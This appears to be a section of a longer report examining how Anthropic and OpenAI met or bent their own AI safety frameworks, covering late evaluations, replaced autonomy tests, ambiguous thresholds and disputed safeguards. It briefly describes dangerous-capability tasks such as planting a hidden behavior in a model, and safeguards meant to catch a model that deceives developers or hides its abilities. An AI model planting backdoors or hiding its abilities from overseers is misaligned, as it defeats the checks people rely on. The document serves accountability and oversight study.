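Stein-Perlman first criticised the new standard as too vague, then reconsidered. Nobody knows in advance which defences will work best, so a company that commits to particular ones may waste effort on them. That is a good reason not to promise specific measures years ahead, but it does not justify withholding a list of the measures already in place, which Anthropic had said it would publish. When Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described some of the security measures it was using.

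### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, about three weeks after Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card.

The next day, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". This supplied the deadline that the 2023 framework had lacked, but only for models that OpenAI considered frontier, a term the announcement did not define. OpenAI's six examples of releases for which it had published findings included o3-mini, a small and cheap model, and Operator, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, so it had not limited publication to its largest models.

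OpenAI's reason may still have been sound. It had already published findings for GPT-4.5, a larger model, and for o1, which it had trained to reason at length, and GPT-4.1 may have added no new danger. In that case, GPT-4.1 would not have changed the scorecard if the scorecard tracked the highest risk across the company's models. But OpenAI was marketing GPT-4.1 as better at coding than GPT-4o, and coding skill matters for both cyberattacks and autonomy. Readers needed test results, which a system card would have provided, to confirm that the model was no more dangerous than its predecessors.

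### Mythos Preview and the meaning of "public"

A year later, Anthropic faced a similar dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must also publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significant risks beyond those of the public models.

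Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. The discussion, in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), came out on 7 April, the day the company announced the model. Anthropic gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could look for security flaws in important software. It did not offer the model to the general public. Anthropic said many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

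*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this early access probably broke the first rule. Anthropic had cited that rule in the model's system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion, which suggests that it regarded the April release as a public deployment. According to the post, if limited access for 40 organisations was public, there was no principled reason to treat the launch partners' earlier access differently.

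Some replies to *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* disputed this. One commenter thought "public deployment" naturally meant that members of the public could use the model, which they couldn't. The commenter suggested that the passage in the system card might be left over from an earlier card, or from a time when Anthropic was planning a general release. Another was tired of this kind of defence and thought Anthropic should stop making ambiguous promises if it didn't want people to hold it to ones it hadn't intended. The author accepted that the narrower reading was reasonable, but noted that the policy would then not cover a release to a handful of outside companies. No reply was identifiably from Anthropic.

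The post's argument from consistency is good, but it depends on the meaning of "public", which Anthropic had not defined. If "public" means available to everyone, this rule did not require the discussion that Anthropic published. If it means available to at least some people outside the company, the discussion was weeks late.

The 30-day rule is even harder to apply. Anthropic published its risk update 42 days after it began using the model internally, but the 30 days run from when it "determines" that the model poses significant extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for deciding that. If Anthropic reached that conclusion on 9 March or later, or never reached it, it complied. In the update, Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models", which doesn't settle whether the increase was significant. The author was unsure whether Anthropic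 had broken this rule. That May, Anthropic revised its approach to such updates in version 3.3 of the policy, and its summary of the changes does not mention Mythos.

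## Anthropic's report on its own lapses

On 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

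In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic reported on what it called its first review of how well it had followed the framework, and said that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The announcement covers only three of the four lapses. The fourth, the missing buffer, appears on a supplementary page, although the timing of the whole testing scheme depended on that buffer.

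### The late evaluations

Anthropic set this deadline in calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much a finished model gains from better fine-tuning, prompts and tools.

A three-day delay hardly matters by Anthropic's figures. In version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that such improvements had been equivalent to roughly tripling effective compute each year. At that pace, three days would add about 1 percent. Progress is uneven, and an important new technique could have appeared in those three days, but that was very unlikely. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to refine their elicitation, which made the evaluations better.

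An outsider would need both completion dates to detect such a delay. Suppose a company finishes one round on 10 April and the next on 13 July, three days late. A system card that gave only the July date would look normal. Neither date would help an attacker, so a company could publish both with almost no risk.

Even with both dates, the answer is debatable, because version 1.0 did not specify whether a round counted from its start or its finish. If the second round in the example began on 20 June, Anthropic started it well within three months of finishing the first. Anthropic acknowledged the ambiguity in its definition but still counted itself late.

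No public document seems to have revealed the delay before October. In May 2024, Anthropic said it re-tested its most capable model every three months. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, published that June, gives no test dates. Anthropic described the June tests as more than its policy formally required, since the new model had not reached the fourfold trigger. It did not mention the three-month rule.

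Anthropic also didn't say which round was late. It was probably one held after June, whose results Anthropic had not yet published. If the June tests had been the most recent, another round would have been due by the end of September, and Anthropic would have been at least two weeks late when it published its list.

### The replaced autonomy tasks

Besides the fake programming interface, version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had four other autonomy tasks for the model: writing a worm that spread to poorly secured computers, planting a hidden behavior in an open-source language model, breaking into a flawed server, and adding a feature to Flask, a popular toolkit for building websites.

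In the June 2024 addendum, Anthropic reported that it instead judged autonomy by whether the model could write professional-quality code that passed prepared checks. This resembled another evaluation in the same document, in which the model received a real open-source codebase and a plain-language request to fix a bug or add a feature. The model could run its code and correct its mistakes, but it could not see the checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of those problems and Claude 3 Opus 38 percent.

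Whether the switch broke the policy depends on which passage one reads. Anthropic had called the five tasks placeholders and predicted that they would almost certainly change. But it had also promised to record any update in the policy, with the board's approval, before carrying it out, and it gave "slightly modifying the set of evaluations" as an example of an update. In October it conceded only that an ambiguity "could be interpreted as" requiring an update.

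The stricter reading looks better. In explaining version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, which would be an odd complaint if the old policy had not required approval. (What the autonomy threshold itself meant was the subject of a separate dispute.)

Anthropic said the new tests were a stronger measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. They may well have been more precise, because a score on five tasks can move only in steps of 20 percentage points, while a score on a large set of coding problems can move in much smaller ones. But only one of the original five, the Flask task, is ordinary programming. The other four involve theft, intrusion or sabotage, and fixing bugs is at best indirect evidence of a model's ability to do those. A board asked to approve the change in advance could have questioned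 whether the added precision justified losing more direct evidence of that ability.

Outsiders could have caught this lapse by comparing version 1.0 with the June addendum, because the tests had changed while the policy had not. Anthropic's admission refers to its "most recent" evaluations, which may be a later round, but the June addendum already showed the change.

### The missing elicitation techniques

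Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. In best-of-N sampling, the tester collects several answers to the same question and keeps the best. If a model solves a problem on one try in twenty, at least one of 32 tries will succeed about 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³²). An attacker gains from this only if they can recognise the good answer. That is easy when a program either runs or crashes, but much harder with an untried procedure in biology. The five original autonomy tasks already allowed ten tries each, so the omission probably mattered most in tests that took a single answer per question.

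These are standard methods, and Anthropic used chain-of-thought prompting and repeated sampling for its own benchmark results. The *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that Claude 3 Opus scored 53.3 percent on a set of difficult science questions with chain-of-thought prompting and five worked examples. When the model answered each question 32 times and the testers took the most common answer, it scored 59.5 percent, about six points higher. Taking the most common answer differs slightly from picking the best one, but both rely on asking repeatedly. Anthropic therefore used less elicitation in some of its tests for dangerous abilities than in its benchmark tests.

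This lapse is hard to blame on ambiguous wording. Version 1.0 called for elicitation techniques close to the best Anthropic knew, and the company described the missing ones as basic.

Anthropic has given inconsistent accounts of the damage. In the announcement, it said it might have gotten "slightly better" performance from its models. On the supplementary page, it called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. A member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's own safety work, then corrected this in an online discussion. This person wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

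The team member gave the most believable version, because they conceded more and separated the size of the error from its consequences. Suppose the threshold is 50 points. If a model scores 20 when it should have scored 30, the test was poor but the company's decision was right. If it scores 45 when it should have scored 55, the same 10-point error hides a breach. Stein-Perlman did not believe the company's original wording, but thought better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed a model over a threshold.

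Readers can't check the distance because Anthropic kept the report that describes these gaps internal. Earlier, in May 2024, Anthropic's teams estimated how Claude 3 Opus would do on the warning tests after three more months of elicitation work and no further training. They gave it a roughly 30 percent chance of passing the autonomy test, the same chance of passing at least one of the CBRN tests, and a 5 percent chance of passing the cyberattack test. Anthropic had set the warning tests below the real thresholds, and one forecaster later said their own estimate was about tests that hadn't been written yet. The estimates therefore don't contradict the team member, but they put the model closer to the warning line than "minimal risk" suggests.

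Before October, Anthropic had publicly disclosed only part of this problem. In March, it wrote that it could improve elicitation on the autonomy and CBRN tasks with more time, and that it had built extra margin into its thresholds for this reason. In June, it warned that its results might understate what Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do, because a model trained to be harmless may hedge its answers. Readers could not have learned from either statement that some tests lacked such basic techniques. The board received more information, because the stress-testing team sent it reflections on possible under-elicitation along with the Opus results. Anthropic also summarised those reflections for the US Department of Commerce.

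### The sixfold safety buffer

In March, Anthropic was counting on the margin in its thresholds to make up for weak elicitation. In October, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the promised margin.

If a model with an effective compute of 1 narrowly misses the trigger, the next test is due at 4, and the outcome then depends on how far the model really was from being dangerous.

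| Effective compute at which the model becomes dangerous | What happens at the next test, at 4 |
|---|---|
| 6 | The test comes in time, with a factor of 1.5 to spare |
| 4 | The test comes just as the model becomes dangerous |
| 3 | The model is already dangerous when the test starts |

Evaluations take time, and Anthropic wanted the spare factor of 1.5 so that it could keep training safely while they took place.

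Testers can't tell from a test score alone how much more compute would make a model dangerous. Suppose they set the trigger at 50 percent on a biology test and believe that a model becomes dangerous at 63 percent. Two models both score 50 percent. If each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points to the first model's score, it reaches 63 percent after 2.6 doublings, or about a sixfold increase. If each doubling adds 10 points to the second model's score, it reaches 63 percent after only 1.3 doublings, or about a 2.5-fold increase, and passes the danger point before the next test.

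To tell these cases apart, the testers need to forecast how the ability grows with scale, and the forecast has to hold for models larger than any they have measured. It can fail if the ability stays flat for a long time and then jumps. The testers also have to be right about the 63 percent, which they can't get from a scaling curve because it is a judgement about real-world danger.

Anthropic said that it could not yet confidently predict the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal for now because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it might need quantitative predictions later. This seems slightly inconsistent with its statement in May that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities that made its properties unusually difficult to anticipate.

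Anthropic had written in 2023 only that it "aimed" for a sixfold buffer, so it may have been stricter than the text required when it listed this as a shortfall. Outsiders probably would not have noticed the shortfall. In May, Anthropic had said it hoped to one day predict precisely how capable its next models would be, which implied that it couldn't yet. In the June addendum, it called its thresholds conservative but did not say how much effective compute separated them from danger. A suspicious reader might have guessed from this that the buffer was unreliable but could not have proved it.

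Anthropic has not named the domain that lacked an established buffer, and its October list did not identify the tests that lacked basic elicitation. If both lapses affected the same domain, the buffer meant to make up for weak elicitation was in doubt, and treating each lapse separately as a minimal risk would understate the problem.

### Looser rules in version 2.0

Anthropic rewrote the rule behind each of the four lapses.

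| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests every three months | Full tests once six months of improvements have accumulated, "ideally" finished within about a month |
| Choice of tests | Five placeholder tasks, with updates to the policy going through the board | No fixed tests, but a written case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Elicitation | Close to the best known techniques | Enough to match a realistic attacker, with some basic fine-tuning as a minimum |
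| Distance to danger | A sixfold buffer | An informal forecast of how results will change by the next round |

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger. It also said it was now systematically tracking gaps in elicitation and would try to clear up ambiguities in the policy before they caused trouble. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, but did not have to, limit further training to less than a fourfold increase, which would partly replace the old buffer.

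Anthropic is open to criticism for missing a deadline by three days and then giving itself three more months. SaferAI, a group that grades companies' safety frameworks, gave the new policy a lower grade than the old one. Stein-Perlman thought six months was acceptable for the time being but would not be once models came closer to being dangerous. Stein-Perlman also disliked the promise to check "routinely" whether a full round was due, because it included no schedule for the checks.

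Anthropic answered that the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. This explanation has some merit. A hurried team is likely to leave out elicitation techniques like the missing ones, and OpenAI's week with GPT-4o had shown how a deadline can limit testing. It also makes sense that a company learns after a year which of its rules were badly designed.

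Still, the argument supports a longer interval better than it supports dropping three-month testing. Anthropic could have kept a small set of automated tests every three months and done the more labor-intensive work every six. It has also published nothing about how its teams divided their time, so outsiders cannot check its claim that the deadlines were taking time away from better tests.

With the longer interval, gains could also exceed the old sixfold buffer. At Anthropic's estimate of threefold a year, improvements made after the main training run come to about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. If those gains came on top of a full fourfold increase from training, the total would be about 5.3-fold under the old interval, which is within the buffer, but 6.9-fold under the new one. This is a worst case built on an informal estimate. Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision,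 so the longer interval broke no rule, but both changes reduced the same margin of safety.

The new interval made a difference the following year. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Claude Opus 4.1 did not need a new round of evaluations in August 2025 because it was less than fourfold ahead of Claude Opus 4 and had not accumulated six months of improvements. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, so a three-month rule would have required another round by the end of August. The company ran automated tests on Opus 4.1 voluntarily.

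### Reporting a breach from inside

Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice a late test or a missing technique. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised them a way to report noncompliance anonymously, but only as part of reaching ASL-3. Staff could already send anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer by May 2024, a year before the company first applied ASL-3 safeguards.

That officer is an awkward choice to receive these complaints, because under version 2.0 the officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether a model has stayed below its thresholds, and the officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. An employee who thinks the company has broken an ambiguous rule therefore complains to the person who interprets it. The job has also gone to senior technical leaders who co-founded the company. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, its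 chief science officer, would take over from Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer.

Version 2.0 has some protections against this conflict. Anthropic promised to investigate potential breaches, to protect people who report them from retaliation, and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to a board member. The officer must tell the board promptly about any breach that poses material risk, but may leave minor ones for a quarterly summary. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement agreement would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

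The company later published the reporting policy. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in the AI industry, found that it covers suspected breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct, including other violations of law, to separate policies that were not public. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, but it seemed to AIWI that research partners and outside evaluators could use the channel too.

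Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March. The revision added reporting channels, aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP, and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option could matter because two of the four lapses in 2024 involved rules that Anthropic considered ambiguous, and an employee who isn't sure a rule has been broken may hesitate to file a formal complaint.

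The public can learn from all this how an employee can report a breach, but not whether anyone has. In version 2.0, Anthropic promised to periodically release information about internal reports of potential noncompliance. A yearly count of reports, including how many Anthropic upheld, would have largely met that promise without identifying anyone. As of May 2026, Anthropic's public log of policy updates has no such count, and no second list of lapses like the one from October 2024. An outsider can't tell from the log whether there were any lapses worth listing in those 19 months.

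### How much an admission is worth

The admissions in Anthropic's list are easy to believe because they embarrassed the company and outsiders could have proved at most one of them, the change of autonomy tasks. The claim that each lapse posed minimal risk deserves less trust because it helped the company and rests on scores and reports that Anthropic did not publish with the list.

The list may also be incomplete. One of the two lessons Anthropic drew from the review was that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance, and after a year of poor tracking it may have missed some lapses. For instance, the list doesn't mention that the ASL-3 security measures were listed late. It is also odd that this was a "first" review, because version 1.0 required the Responsible Scaling Officer to report deficiencies to the board every quarter. Those reports may have been narrower than a full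 review, or they may not have caught much.

Anthropic has been less forthcoming about some other changes. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The main version history did not mention the removal, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. Dropping a promise is different from breaking one, but in both cases readers who rely on the company's own summary learn only what the company chose to include.

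A company that reports no lapses is even harder to judge. If 80 percent of companies broke some rule in the first year of a new framework, and a quarter of those admitted it, 75 percent of the companies reporting no lapses would still have broken a rule (60 out of every 80). These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, a report of no lapses would only slightly lower the chance that a company had broken a rule. The report would be stronger evidence if the company said who had looked for lapses, which rules they had checked and what records they had seen.

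Anthropic deserves credit for reviewing its own conduct and publishing the four lapses it found, even though it left out the test dates, the scores and the name of the domain, which readers would have needed to check its claim that the risk was minimal. Ranking companies by their known lapses would be a mistake, because it would put Anthropic below a rival that never carried out a review and would discourage companies from publishing their lapses in the future.

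## Disputes over what a threshold or safeguard required

In October 2024, Anthropic conceded that it had changed its autonomy tests without updating its policy. Stein-Perlman had already made a more serious charge, that Anthropic was ignoring the threshold the original tests were supposed to measure. Nobody claimed that a model had crossed that threshold, but the dispute was about what Anthropic would have had to do if one had. It ended when Stein-Perlman retracted the charge.

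### Claude 3 Opus and the yellow line

Anthropic gave two conflicting descriptions of the threshold in version 1.0 of its policy. In the main text, a model was at ASL-3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks in an appendix. In the appendix, Anthropic called the same tests "warning sign evaluations" and said it had chosen 50 percent as a cautious figure, to create the sixfold safety buffer. It also called the five tasks examples and placeholders. A model that passed half the tasks was therefore at ASL-3 under the main text but only approaching it under the appendix.

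Anthropic used two more names for this score in 2024. In the Claude 3 model card, published in March, it called the score a "pre-specified warning indicator for ASL-3". In a longer evaluation report in May, it called the score a "yellow line" and said that the policy clearly defined such lines, although version 1.0 does not use the term.

Anthropic paired its yellow lines with red lines, which *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* (2024) defined as abilities that would make a model too risky to store or deploy under ASL-2 safeguards. An Anthropic employee wrote in the comments on the post that yellow-line tests were easier to run and that a model that failed them would also fail the red-line tests.

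Claude 3 Opus fell below the score, whatever that score is called. It failed at least three of the five tasks. It completed an easier version of the task of faking Anthropic's API, one that did not require registering a misspelled web address and running the service there. When asked to plant a hidden behavior in an open-source model, it fine-tuned a smaller model but could not get training to work across several processors.

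Stein-Perlman read the May report and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards.
2. In the May report, Anthropic treated that score as only a yellow line, which implied that it would not necessarily respond to a pass as the policy required.
3. Anthropic had not amended the policy to allow this.
4. Anthropic was therefore ignoring its own threshold.

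Stein-Perlman accepted that there had been no breach, since Claude 3 Opus had not reached the threshold, and thought it quite plausible that the threshold was too low, but said that in that case Anthropic should raise it officially. It was also unclear to Stein-Perlman what the score represented. Read literally, it defined an ASL-3 model, but Anthropic had presumably meant to set it a sixfold increase in effective compute below that level. Stein-Perlman noted that nobody had yet contradicted this reading.

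### The reply and the retraction

In October, Stein-Perlman repeated the charge in a discussion of version 2.0. Evan Hubinger, who worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, disputed it, saying the difference was only one of terminology. Staff used "yellow line" for the test score above which they could no longer rule out a red-line ability. A model that reached it should trigger the next safety level, and the line was supposed to be below the point where the dangerous ability was definitely present. Hubinger agreed that the term was confusing and thought the company was trying to move away from it.

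Stein-Perlman didn't accept this at first, replying that the original policy made any model that scored 50 percent an ASL-3 model and didn't let Anthropic judge for itself whether the model really had the ability.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then reread the text and concluded that Hubinger was basically right. The main text refers to a list of tasks, but the appendix describes a kind of task, which should be a simpler precursor to real-world replication and take a human expert two to eight hours. Greenblatt read the threshold as success on half of all such tasks, with the five in the appendix being just a sample. The yellow line in the May report was a score on that sample. On this reading, Anthropic had never said that the threshold itself was merely a yellow line, and it had not clearly changed its policy.

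Stein-Perlman admitted the error ("Mea culpa") and began correcting the claim wherever it had appeared. The published correction, dated 15 October, says that the policy was ambiguous but had not really committed Anthropic to what Stein-Perlman had thought.

### What one success in ten attempts means

Greenblatt still objected that a warning line should be below the level it warns about, and this one apparently wasn't. If the five tasks are a fair sample of the tasks that define the threshold, a score of 50 percent on them is an estimate of the threshold itself, with no margin. Five tasks are also very few. A model that could pass 60 percent of all such tasks would be over the threshold, but about 32 percent of the time it would pass two or fewer of five random tasks, and the testers would then conclude that it was safely below.

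Greenblatt could think of one reason the test might be cautious after all, which was that a model needed only one success in ten attempts to pass a task. Suppose a model has a 7 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all ten is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48 percent, so it passes the task about 52 percent of the time. Anthropic described the threshold as a 50 percent success rate, which on five tasks means passing at least three. If all five tasks are equally hard for the model, it has about a 53 percent chance of meeting that threshold, even though it fails 93 percent of its attempts.

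| Chance of success on each attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% |
| 3% | 26% | 12% |
| 7% | 52% | 53% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

Under this rule, a model with broad but unreliable abilities is more likely to reach the threshold than one with narrow but reliable abilities. A model that always completes two of the tasks and never completes the other three succeeds on 40 percent of its attempts but can't reach the threshold. Anthropic counted this way because it reasoned that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved easily until it succeeds most of the time.

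Any margin the rule creates between the yellow line and the red line depends on how Anthropic would have scored the red line. If one success in ten also counted as a pass there, both lines would be equally easy to reach and the rule would create no margin. The margin could be large if the red line required a model to complete the tasks reliably. Anthropic stated the rule only for the tests in the appendix, so either reading is possible.

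The chance of meeting the threshold also depends on the number of attempts. In the Claude 3 model card, Anthropic reported that it had sometimes run fewer than ten trials. With five attempts per task instead of ten, the model with a 7 percent success rate would pass a given task about 30 percent of the time, and its chance of meeting the threshold would fall from 53 to 17 percent. The real effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic ran fewer trials only when the model repeatedly made no progress or when more trials could not have changed the result.

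### Where the first inference failed

Stein-Perlman fairly reads the main text of version 1.0 as requiring ASL-3 safeguards if a model passed half the tasks. But this reading leaves out the procedure for false alarms, under which Anthropic could resume training after a pause if it judged the test "overly conservative" and replaced it. Stein-Perlman was therefore wrong that version 1.0 left no room for judgement, although it allowed judgement only after a pause.

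The weakest step was the second, that a yellow line let Anthropic avoid the required response. In May, the Anthropic employee in the discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* had already explained that if a model passed a yellow-line test, the company would have to pause training and deployment until it had either put stronger safeguards in place or run new tests showing that the model was below the red line. This is almost the procedure in version 1.0. The employee didn't mention updating the policy, but a forum reply is not a complete statement of the rules.

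Anthropic had not amended the policy, but it had no need to if the May report had only renamed the score. The lack of an amendment therefore does not by itself show that Anthropic was ignoring its threshold.

Some of the criticism still holds, including Greenblatt's point about the missing margin. He argued that either the yellow line was badly designed, or Anthropic had come to think that these five tasks were much easier than the kind of task they represented and had not said so in the report.

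Anthropic's staff also described the two lines in ways that are hard to reconcile with the policy. The employee in the May discussion said that yellow-line tests provided one buffer below the red lines, and that the red lines were themselves a sixfold buffer below real danger. Version 1.0 of the policy has only one buffer, between the 50 percent score and the danger. If that score had become the yellow line in a two-buffer scheme, the red line had to be above it, and Anthropic had not published a score for the red line.

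The employee's example of a yellow-line test makes the problem worse. It was an autonomy task without the step of registering a misspelled web address, which is close to the version that Claude 3 Opus passed. The example suggests that the full task was a red-line test, as Stein-Perlman had assumed, but the May report set the yellow line at a score of 50% on the suite of five tasks.

Anthropic later described the old threshold in terms close to Stein-Perlman's first reading. In the change log for version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it had replaced the autonomy threshold with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt further evaluation "rather than triggering higher safety standards automatically". The company explained that it no longer thought abilities at this level required ASL-3 safeguards. Stein-Perlman had suspected Anthropic of making this change without saying so, and Anthropic now made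 it openly, by the route Stein-Perlman had recommended. Stein-Perlman was right to withdraw the accusation, but may have conceded too much about what the threshold originally meant.

Another reader had objected to the same sentence in version 1.0 for nearly the opposite reason. If a score defines ASL-3, a model that fails the tests is below ASL-3 by definition, even if it failed only because the testers did not draw out its full abilities. This reader asked Anthropic to define the ability itself and treat the tests as evidence of it. Version 2.0 moved toward this by requiring Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from a described ability. This is a better way to think about danger, but it gives outsiders no number to check.

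### Whether Anthropic had to define ASL-4

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic also promised to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Obsolete reported that the policy still did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic employee called this false in an online discussion and pointed to two thresholds in version 2.2. CBRN-4 is the ability to give substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state, and AI R&D-4 is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The employee said the company had tested Opus 4 for both before release and ruled them out.

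Only one of these examples, CBRN-4, supports the reply. It corresponds to ASL-4, although Anthropic wrote only that it "expect[ed]" to need ASL-4 safeguards at that point and would describe them in a later update. Despite its number, AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, along with a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, requires ASL-4 security. After hearing from the company, Obsolete accepted that the policy contained ability thresholds for ASL-4. Its remaining objection was that the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the 2023 promise had also covered.

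Anthropic could reply that the promise no longer applied. It dropped the commitment in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, because it thought thresholds did not fall naturally into numbered levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The charge is therefore weak if the relevant date is Opus 4's release in May. But the original deadline came during training, when a model triggered the ASL-3 tests, and outsiders do not know whether Opus 4 did so before the end of March.

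Opus 4 may not have reached the threshold. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards because the model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests used as proxies for weapons work, and because some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The company said it was acting as a precaution and had not established that the model needed the safeguards. On the public evidence, Anthropic abandoned a promise shortly before it would have had to show compliance, which deserves criticism but does not prove a breach.

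### Insiders and the theft of model weights

The ASL-3 safeguards include protection against the theft of model weights. Anthropic published version 2.2 on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. This version listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers Anthropic had to be "highly protected" against, as industrial espionage had been listed in 2023, but it narrowed the protection against insiders. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from that protection, and it now excluded every insider who had access to systems that process the weights or who could request that access.

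Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was still promising more than it could deliver. Copies of its model weights sit on machines in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved it, the company's espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines. Anthropic's commitment covered corporate espionage teams, so it had to be highly protected against this, and Habryka didn't believe it was.

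An Anthropic staff member replied that the May update had put this scenario out of scope. The staff member considered people with authorised access a natural category, whoever employed them, and said a US government definition of insider threats seemed to support that. Habryka answered that "insider" plainly meant Anthropic's own employees, or at most its contractors. He had asked between five and fifteen people, and none had read it the other way. He estimated that the wider meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the protection, when readers would have expected 50 to 100.

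The two disagreed less about the risk than about the wording. The staff member worried mainly about lone terrorists and small groups, and thought that theft by a cloud company would add little risk at this level of model capability. Habryka agreed that leaving out the large cloud companies might be sensible, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of them would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Another participant thought that was far too high, because the theft would be a felony and would permanently damage the company. But Anthropic had promised protection against a type of attacker, and the fact that an attack is unlikely doesn't mean the target is well protected. The staff member said their reading might be idiosyncratic and promised to push for clearer wording.

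Habryka had the better reading of "insider". Anthropic applied the exclusion to "internal employees" and covered partners' data centers in a separate clause, which required it to document how models there would meet the same standard. But a second exclusion might have kept Anthropic in compliance. It covered about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack using unknown software flaws. Habryka thought the cloud companies did not belong in this group, because a company with physical access would not need such an attack and because too many other firms would then qualify. However, Anthropic defined the group by what its members can do, whatever method they would use, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft are strong candidates for any list of ten. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic was in breach, even if the cloud companies could have taken the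 weights easily, which outsiders could not test.

Under a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer when the text is "unintentionally ambiguous", and aims to clarify it in the next update. This is practical, but it also lets Anthropic decide any disagreement that it classes as an ambiguity.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

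OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity. Its revised framework calls for several protections at that rating, including a set meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them while they use it heavily inside the company.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI had not put these misalignment safeguards in place. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the group's case, which comes largely from OpenAI's safety report on the model. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

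In its defense, OpenAI said that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, so under its reading the model did not yet need the safeguards. If a "high" cyber rating is enough by itself, the framework required them from the day OpenAI assigned the rating.

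The narrower rule makes some sense, because a model that works for a few minutes while a programmer watches has less opportunity to cause trouble than one that runs alone for days. But according to Gallagher, OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. A model can hardly demonstrate an ability without a good test for it, so even on OpenAI's own reading, the company had not shown that the safeguards were unnecessary. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required Anthropic to treat a threshold as crossed if it could not rule that out.

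The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the framework was unambiguous. OpenAI disagreed. Some laws by then required developers to follow their published frameworks, but no independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

OpenAI's defense applied only briefly because it depended on a fact about one model, and within months the company had models that could work alone for days.

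### OpenAI's "critical" level

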